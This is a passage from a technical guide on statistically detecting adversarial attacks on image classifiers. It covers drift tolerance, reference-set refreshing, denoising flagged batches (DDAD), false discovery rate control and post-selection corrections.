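3. Flag the batch if the result exceeds ε + σz_α/√m, where σ is an estimate of how much NAMMD varies from sample to sample.

This threshold relies on a bell-curve approximation, so the false-alarm guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. A permutation test can't set it, because reshuffling shows how far apart two groups tend to be when they come from the same distribution, and here an acceptable batch may come from a different one. In one check, Zhou, Peng and colleagues set the tolerance to the distance between ImageNet and a variant of it, then tested new samples from the same pair. Across four variants and samples of 500 to 2,000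 images, the false-alarm rate was between 2.7% and 5.2% at a nominal 5%.

The test replaces the assumption that clean traffic never changes with the assumption that harmless changes never exceed ε. Someone has to estimate ε, and the test treats that estimate as exact. If no suitable pair of data sets exists for estimating ε, Zhou, Peng and colleagues suggest adding noise to clean data, using the largest amount that seems negligible for the application.

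Tolerating drift reduces the test's power. Suppose the average-score test tolerates a drift of 0.1 standard deviations, and each attack raises the score by one standard deviation. The table gives the batch sizes needed for 90% power at α = 5% when clean scores have not drifted.

| Contamination fraction | Testing for equality | Tolerating a drift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 11 |
| 20% | 215 | about 860 |
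| 10% | about 860 | Impossible at any size |

A tolerance only slightly weakens detection of a concentrated attack, but it lets an attacker contaminate some of the traffic with little risk of being detected. For NAMMD, the sample size that guarantees a given power grows with 1/(NAMMD − ε)², where ε is the tolerance, so detecting an attack just outside the tolerance also takes a very large batch.

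The raised threshold for CIFAR-10.1 is an informal closeness test. Zhou and colleagues leave a formal version for VD and PCD to future work.

### Matching the class mix

If only the class mix has changed, the operator can draw a reference set with the same class shares as current traffic. For a per-input detector, the operator can weight the calibration scores to the same effect. In the example where dogs rise from 20% to 40% of traffic, each stored dog image gets a weight of 2 and every other image gets a weight of 0.75.

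The new assumption is that images within each class look the same as before and that the operator knows each class's current share of the traffic. The classifier's labels are a poor source for these shares because the attack aims to change those labels. If an attack makes the classifier label cats as dogs, a reference set matched to the predicted labels will contain more dogs, which hides part of the evidence of the attack. Independent records, such as a shop's count of products uploaded in each category, are safer. Running a separate test for each class doesn't require knowing the shares, but it leaves fewer inputs per test and still requires a trustworthy way to sort inputs by class.

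### Weighting the stored inputs

Barber and colleagues describe a more general approach that weights each stored input by how much more common such inputs are now than when the operator collected them. This restores the guarantee if the weights are known, but they are hard to estimate for images. Correia and Louizos instead learn weights from unlabelled new data, to correct the error rates of ordinary predictions. In attack detection, unlabelled traffic may contain the attack. The weights could then favour stored images that resemble the attack, which would raise the threshold and let it through. The weights should therefore come from traffic that the operator has independent reason to trust.

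Weights based only on age avoid this problem, as long as the stored inputs are clean. If wᵢ is the weight of calibration input i, the p-value becomes

p = (1 + total weight of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (1 + total weight).

Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink by a constant factor ρ with each step into the past. If the distribution drifts by a total variation distance of at most v per step, the false-alarm rate is at most α + 2v/(1 − ρ). If clean traffic changed abruptly k inputs ago and has been stable since, the rate is at most α + ρᵏ. Both results require independent inputs and weights chosen in advance. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* confirms that the weighting preserves the original guarantee when the data are exchangeable.

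In simulations of gradual drift, prediction intervals that should miss 10% of the time missed 16.2% of the time without weighting. Weighting with ρ = 0.99 lowered the miss rate to 11.2% but made the intervals 15% wider.

This remedy adapts slowly when the false-alarm limit is strict. With ρ = 0.99, the weights add up to at most 99, so the p-value can't fall below 1% and the detector can never raise an alarm at α = 0.1%. Alarms at that level require ρ of at least 0.999, which means old calibration inputs keep their influence for longer. After an abrupt change, the detector then needs about 6,900 new calibration inputs before the bound on the extra false-alarm rate falls to 0.1 percentage points.

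### Refreshing the reference set

The most direct way to handle drift is to replace old reference inputs with recent ones. This requires that the operator can recognise clean inputs without relying on the detector, and that traffic changes little between updates.

Larger batches need more frequent refreshes. Suppose clean scores drift by 0.001 standard deviations a day and the operator wants to keep a nominal 5% false-alarm rate below 6%. By the formula above, a refresh is due after about 90 days for a per-input detector, 13 days for batches of 50, and 3 days for batches of 1,000.

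Adding only the inputs that raised no alarm to the reference set leaves out the highest clean scores. If the operator recalibrates for a 5% false alarm rate on these inputs alone, the next threshold is too low and the true rate rises to almost 10%. After nine such refreshes, it is about 40%. Adding all inputs, flagged or not, lets an attacker slowly fill the reference set with adversarial examples, which can raise the threshold too far.

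A safer method is to choose inputs at random, regardless of their scores, and have people check them before they are added to the reference set. A team that checks 500 inputs a day would need about six days to collect the 2,995 that the Neyman–Pearson rule requires for a 0.1% limit. Waiting before adding new inputs allows time to discover hidden attacks, but makes the reference set older.

The same checked inputs can show when the reference set needs refreshing. Before adding any of them to the set, the operator can group them into batches and run the test on each batch. If the batches are independent and the true false-alarm rate is 5%, 100 clean batches would produce ten or more alarms only about 3% of the time. That many alarms would therefore suggest that clean traffic has changed.

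### Inputs that depend on one another

A fresh reference set does not help when inputs within a batch resemble each other. The wild bootstrap that Gao and colleagues used does not require independent inputs, but it assumes that dependence weakens as inputs get farther apart in the sequence. Calibrating on whole clean batches, as described in the previous section, allows any dependence within a batch but assumes that the batches are exchangeable. At α = 0.1%, a conformal version needs at least 999 clean batches, or about 50,000 inputs in batches of 50. The NAMMD closeness test assumes independent inputs, and Zhou, Peng and colleagues leave dependent data to future work.

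Removing near-duplicates before testing is simpler, but it works only if software can recognise them. It also discards evidence if the attacker sends many versions of one image. For video, the operator can test widely spaced frames instead of consecutive ones, assuming the scene changes enough between them. At one frame every ten seconds, a batch of 50 takes more than eight minutes to fill.

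## Deciding what to do with a flagged batch

When Grosse and colleagues introduced their MMD test for adversarial examples, they noted its main limitation, which is that it can detect an attack but can't identify the manipulated inputs.

Even if many alarms are real, nearly all the inputs in flagged batches can be clean. In the earlier example of a service that tests 20,000 batches of 50 a day at α = 0.1%, about 20 clean batches and nine attacked ones raise an alarm. If each attacked batch contains five attacks, the 29 flagged batches hold 1,450 inputs, and only 45 (3%) are adversarial.

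### Four responses, from mild to severe

The operator can respond in several ways, listed here from least to most costly for honest users.

1. **Slow down or inspect the source.** Zhou and colleagues suggest throttling the source or sending the traffic to a person for review. A false alarm then costs honest users some time. This works best when each account has its own batch.
2. **Run a more expensive detector on the batch.** If nearly all traffic is clean and α = 5%, only about one batch in 20 reaches this detector, so it can be much slower than one that checks everything. It never sees the attacks in batches that passed the first test.
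3. **Clean every input.** A program tries to remove any manipulation from all 50 inputs, and the classifier then labels them as usual. Everyone gets an answer, but some answers for clean inputs become wrong.
4. **Discard the batch.** All the honest users in it lose their answers. This is easier to justify when screening training data, unless clean examples are scarce, as with medical images of rare diseases.

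For the second step, Grosse and colleagues added an output class to the classifier and trained it to put adversarial examples there. It did so more than 80% of the time on two of their three data sets. On the third, it seldom caught them, but attackers had to make changes 150% larger to fool it. They acknowledge that this approach is vulnerable to attacks that use optimisation to find small changes, such as Carlini and Wagner's.

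### Cleaning instead of discarding: DDAD

Zhang and colleagues designed DDAD so that every input in a flagged batch would still get an answer. They first tune an MMD kernel to separate clean images from adversarial ones. They then train a denoiser on adversarial images with added random noise, so that its output has a low MMD from clean images and the classifier labels that output correctly.

In use, a batch passes through the denoiser only if its MMD from a set of held-out clean images reaches a threshold. Otherwise, it goes straight to the classifier.

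The next table compares this with denoising everything. The images come from CIFAR-10, and the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels.

| Method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Denoise every batch | 85.07% | 71.76% |
| Denoise only flagged batches | 94.16% | 67.53% |

The batch test raises accuracy by 9.1 percentage points on clean images and lowers it by 4.2 points on attacked ones. If every batch is either entirely clean or entirely adversarial, the test raises overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 68% of batches are attacked. If a successful attack does as much harm as ten ordinary errors, the break-even point drops to about 18%. Both figures are far above the attack rates most operators would expect.

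Denoising a flagged batch also does much less harm than discarding it when the alarm is false. With 50 clean images, denoising causes four or five extra errors, while discarding loses all 50 answers.

Mixed batches are harder to handle because the system has to treat all the images in a batch alike. Zhang and colleagues measured overall accuracy on batches of 100. The second row below is calculated from the previous table, assuming the denoiser works equally well at every level of contamination.

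| Contamination fraction | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoise only flagged batches (measured) | 91.2% | 87.2% | 81.8% | 77.8% | 67.5% |
| Denoise every batch (calculated) | 83.7% | 82.4% | 81.1% | 78.4% | 71.8% |

The test helps most at low contamination, where it often avoids denoising the clean images. By 50% contamination, denoising every image would work slightly better than using the test.

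The accuracy figures under attack may be too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues call the attack adaptive, but each step of their printed algorithm changes the images to *increase* both the classification error and the MMD, with 100 times as much weight on the MMD. An attacker trying to evade the test would lower the MMD. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, they tested DDAD on attacks that are unusually easy to detect.

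### A fragile threshold

DDAD's results on ImageNet depend heavily on the threshold.

| MMD threshold | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 or 0.015 | 76.61% | 53.75% |
| 0.020 or 0.025 | 78.61% | 53.75% |
| 0.030, 0.040 or 0.050 | 78.61% | 0.46% |

At thresholds of 0.015 and below, the system sends some clean batches to the denoiser. At 0.030 and above, it sends attacked batches straight to the classifier, which gets almost every image wrong. The best thresholds therefore lie in a narrow range between these values, and a weaker attack could produce an MMD below that range. On CIFAR-10 the threshold matters much less, and any value from 0.05 to 0.70 gave the same accuracy under the attack in the first table.

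Zhang and colleagues used validation data to choose thresholds of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet, but these do not by themselves enforce their stated false-alarm limit of 5%. An operator could enforce it with 95% confidence by applying the Neyman–Pearson rule to the MMD values of separate clean batches. This needs only 59 batches, or 5,900 images in batches of 100.

### Ranking the inputs

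Zhou and colleagues' per-query contributions to the two USAD statistics, VD and PCD, let the operator examine the most suspicious inputs first. For VD with a Gaussian kernel, let dⱼ be 1 minus the average similarity of query j to the other queries in the batch. The spread of the batch, V_query, is the average of these values, and query j contributes

(V_reference − V_query)(V_reference − dⱼ) / m.

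If the batch is more spread out than the reference set, the largest contributions come from the queries least like the rest of the batch. This helps identify attacks when they are a minority, but is misleading when they are the majority. In the earlier example, the four reference scores have a spread of 0.119. A batch with one clean input scored 0.2 and four attacks each scored 0.9 has a spread of 0.344. The clean input contributes 0.033 to VD and each attack contributes 0.004, so the ranking puts the only clean input first.

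PCD is less prone to this error because its contributions also compare each query with the reference set. But the ranking comes with no guarantee and no cutoff for blocking, so an operator who blocks the top five inputs does not know how many of them are likely to be clean.

### Limiting the share of false discoveries

The operator can decide how many of m single inputs to flag by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, described earlier for a day's batches, to their conformal p-values. The procedure flags the k inputs with the lowest p-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most qk/m. This keeps the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs, at or below q. The share counts as zero when nothing is flagged.

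The proof is short when the p-values are independent.

- Take one clean input, hold all the other p-values fixed, and let K be the number of inputs that the procedure would flag if this input's p-value were zero.
- The procedure flags this input only if its p-value is at most qK/m, and the total number flagged is then K.
- The input therefore adds 1/K to the false share with probability at most qK/m, which is an expected contribution of at most q/m.
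- Adding up the contributions of all the clean inputs gives at most q times the share of inputs that are clean.

Bates and colleagues extend this limit to conformal p-values, which tend to rise and fall together because they share a calibration set. Their theorem assumes that scores are continuous and that clean inputs are independent of one another and of the calibration data.

To flag ten of 1,000 inputs with q = 10%, an operator needs all ten p-values to be at most 0.1 × 10/1,000 = 0.001, which requires at least 999 calibration inputs. With exactly 999, each flagged input must score above every calibration input, and on average about one clean input will do so by chance.

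With that calibration set, the procedure flags either at least ten inputs or none. Flagging a single attack among 1,000 inputs would require a p-value of 0.0001, which would take 9,999 calibration inputs. Weak attacks are also hard to detect individually. On the bell curves, an attack that raises the score by two standard deviations has only a 14% chance of a p-value below 0.001.

The limit on the false discovery rate again holds only on average over calibration sets. With 999 calibration inputs, one set in 20 would let through an average of about three or more clean inputs instead of one. Bates and colleagues' adjusted p-values give a guarantee for most individual calibration sets, but at δ = 10% they need about 4,600 calibration inputs to get as low as 0.001.

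The procedure is stricter than necessary when many of the inputs are attacks. Storey's correction estimates the share of clean inputs from the number of high p-values, which attacks rarely produce. If 12 of 50 p-values are above 0.5, the estimate is (1 + 12)/(50 × 0.5), or 52%, and the operator can raise q from 10% to about 19%. Bates and colleagues prove that this correction also works with conformal p-values.

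The guarantee holds only if the operator fixes q in advance. Trying 5%, then 10%, then 20% until something is flagged breaks it. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) develops a version that lets the operator choose q after seeing the data.

### Why a batch alarm distorts the tests that follow

Zhou and colleagues suggest flagging a batch first and then running a per-input detector on it. If the second test uses the same inputs as the first, its stated false-alarm rate no longer applies within the flagged batches. *Post-selection estimation and testing following aggregated association tests* (Heller, Meir and Chatterjee, 2017) explains this problem in genetics, where researchers test a whole gene and then look for the variants responsible. If an individual result helped to trigger the group's alarm, its distribution given the alarm differs from its distribution without that condition.

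When the average-score test falsely flags a batch of 50 clean inputs, an analyst who then tests each input at an unadjusted 1% level will usually find one that looks adversarial. A clean input normally has a 1% chance of a p-value of 1% or less. In clean batches that raise a false alarm at α = 5%, that chance is about 2%, because high scores helped to cause the alarm. The chance that at least one of the 50 inputs has such a p-value rises from 39% to about 66%.

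The distortion is greatest when a single input can trigger the alarm. If a batch test raises an alarm whenever any input has a p-value of 0.1% or less, every flagged batch contains such an input, so a second test at 0.1% always appears to confirm the first.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has the same problem. With q = 10%, it may flag at least one input in up to 10% of clean batches, and every such flag is false. The average false share over all clean batches is still at most 10%, because batches with no flagged inputs count as zero. But the batch test tends to remove those batches, so the average over the clean batches that remain can be much higher.

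Screening batches first doesn't increase the total number of false alarms on single inputs, because a clean input is no more likely to fail both tests than to fail the second one alone. But it is a mistake to assume that the second test's error rate holds within the flagged batches alone.

### Repairing the second test

The simplest fix is to treat the batch alarm as a reason to watch an account, then test that account's next inputs, which didn't contribute to the alarm. The usual per-input false-alarm guarantee applies to them if the account's clean inputs are exchangeable with the calibration set. This doesn't identify the attacks in the original batch.

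To search the original batch for adversarial inputs, the operator can divide each input's p-value by the batch test's significance level. If the test flags exactly 5% of clean batches and a larger share of attacked ones, a p-value of 0.05% becomes 1%. The correction is severe because it allows for the possibility that the input being tested caused the alarm.

Heller and colleagues also derive a more precise correction, which asks how high an input's score had to be for the alarm to occur, given all the other scores. The same idea works for conformal p-values. If s is the input's score and t is the score it needed, the corrected p-value is

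p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as t).

The alarm occurs only if the new input scores at least t. If that input is clean, it is equally likely to be any one of the inputs that score at least t, counting the calibration inputs, so the usual argument applies to that group. The calibration inputs must not have been used to set the batch threshold.

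For example, the average-score test flags a batch of 50 if its scores add up to more than 11.63. Suppose one input in the batch scores 3.1, and 10 of 9,999 calibration inputs score at least as high, so its ordinary p-value is 0.11%. Its corrected p-value also depends on the other 49 scores.

| Sum of the other 49 scores | Score needed for an alarm | Calibration inputs that reach it | Corrected p-value |
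|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.63 | 516 | 2.1% |
| 20 | −8.37 | 9,999 | 0.11% |

In the second case, the alarm would almost certainly have occurred regardless of this input's score, so the correction changes nothing. The correction reduces detection power only slightly in heavily attacked batches, but much more in borderline ones. *Conformalized Multiple Testing after Data-dependent Selection* takes a similar approach for more general kinds of selection, using held-out data to imitate the selection process.

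The corrected p-values still need an adjustment for testing 50 inputs. Selection can make the p-values negatively dependent, so the result of Bates and colleagues no longer applies. Dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50, or about 4.5, makes the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure valid under any dependence.

*Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses* (2011) corrects for selection across many groups at once. If the batch test flags R of B batches, the operator runs the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure inside each flagged batch with a limit of qR/B. This keeps the expected share of false flags, averaged over the flagged batches, at or below q if the p-values in different batches are independent. With 29 of 20,000 batches flagged and q = 10%, the limit inside each batch is 0.0145%. Flagging five of 50 inputs then requires all five p-values to be about 0.0015% or less, which requires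 roughly 69,000 calibration inputs.

### Counting attacks without identifying them

Sometimes a batch is clearly under attack but no single input stands out. For such cases, *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2023) gives a lower bound on the number of outliers without identifying them. The method tests every group of inputs within the batch at level α. The bound is the size of the batch minus the size of the largest group that the test does not reject.

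The clean inputs form one of these groups, and the test rejects that group with probability at most α. If that group passes, the largest passing group is at least as big, so the bound cannot exceed the true number of attacks. With the average-score test, the program only has to check the lowest score, the two lowest, the three lowest and so on, instead of every group.

Suppose all 50 inputs are attacks that each raise the score by one standard deviation. In a typical batch, the average-score test at α = 5% accepts the 28 lowest scores as a group but rejects the 29 lowest, so the lower bound is 22 attacks. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with q = 10% would typically flag only a few inputs.

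The same method bounds the number of attacks in any part of the batch, and all these bounds hold at once with probability 1 − α. An operator can therefore look at the data first, then pick out the inputs from one account and ask how many are attacks. Choosing the test takes more care, because Magnani and colleagues show that trying several tests and keeping the most striking result raises the error rate. Their method therefore chooses the test without using information about which inputs are calibration data and which are queries.

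The bound can guide the choice among the four responses. A bound of 22 out of 50 supports blocking the source or discarding the batch. A falsely flagged batch can easily produce a bound of one, so that result adds little evidence beyond the alarm and favours a milder response such as inspection.
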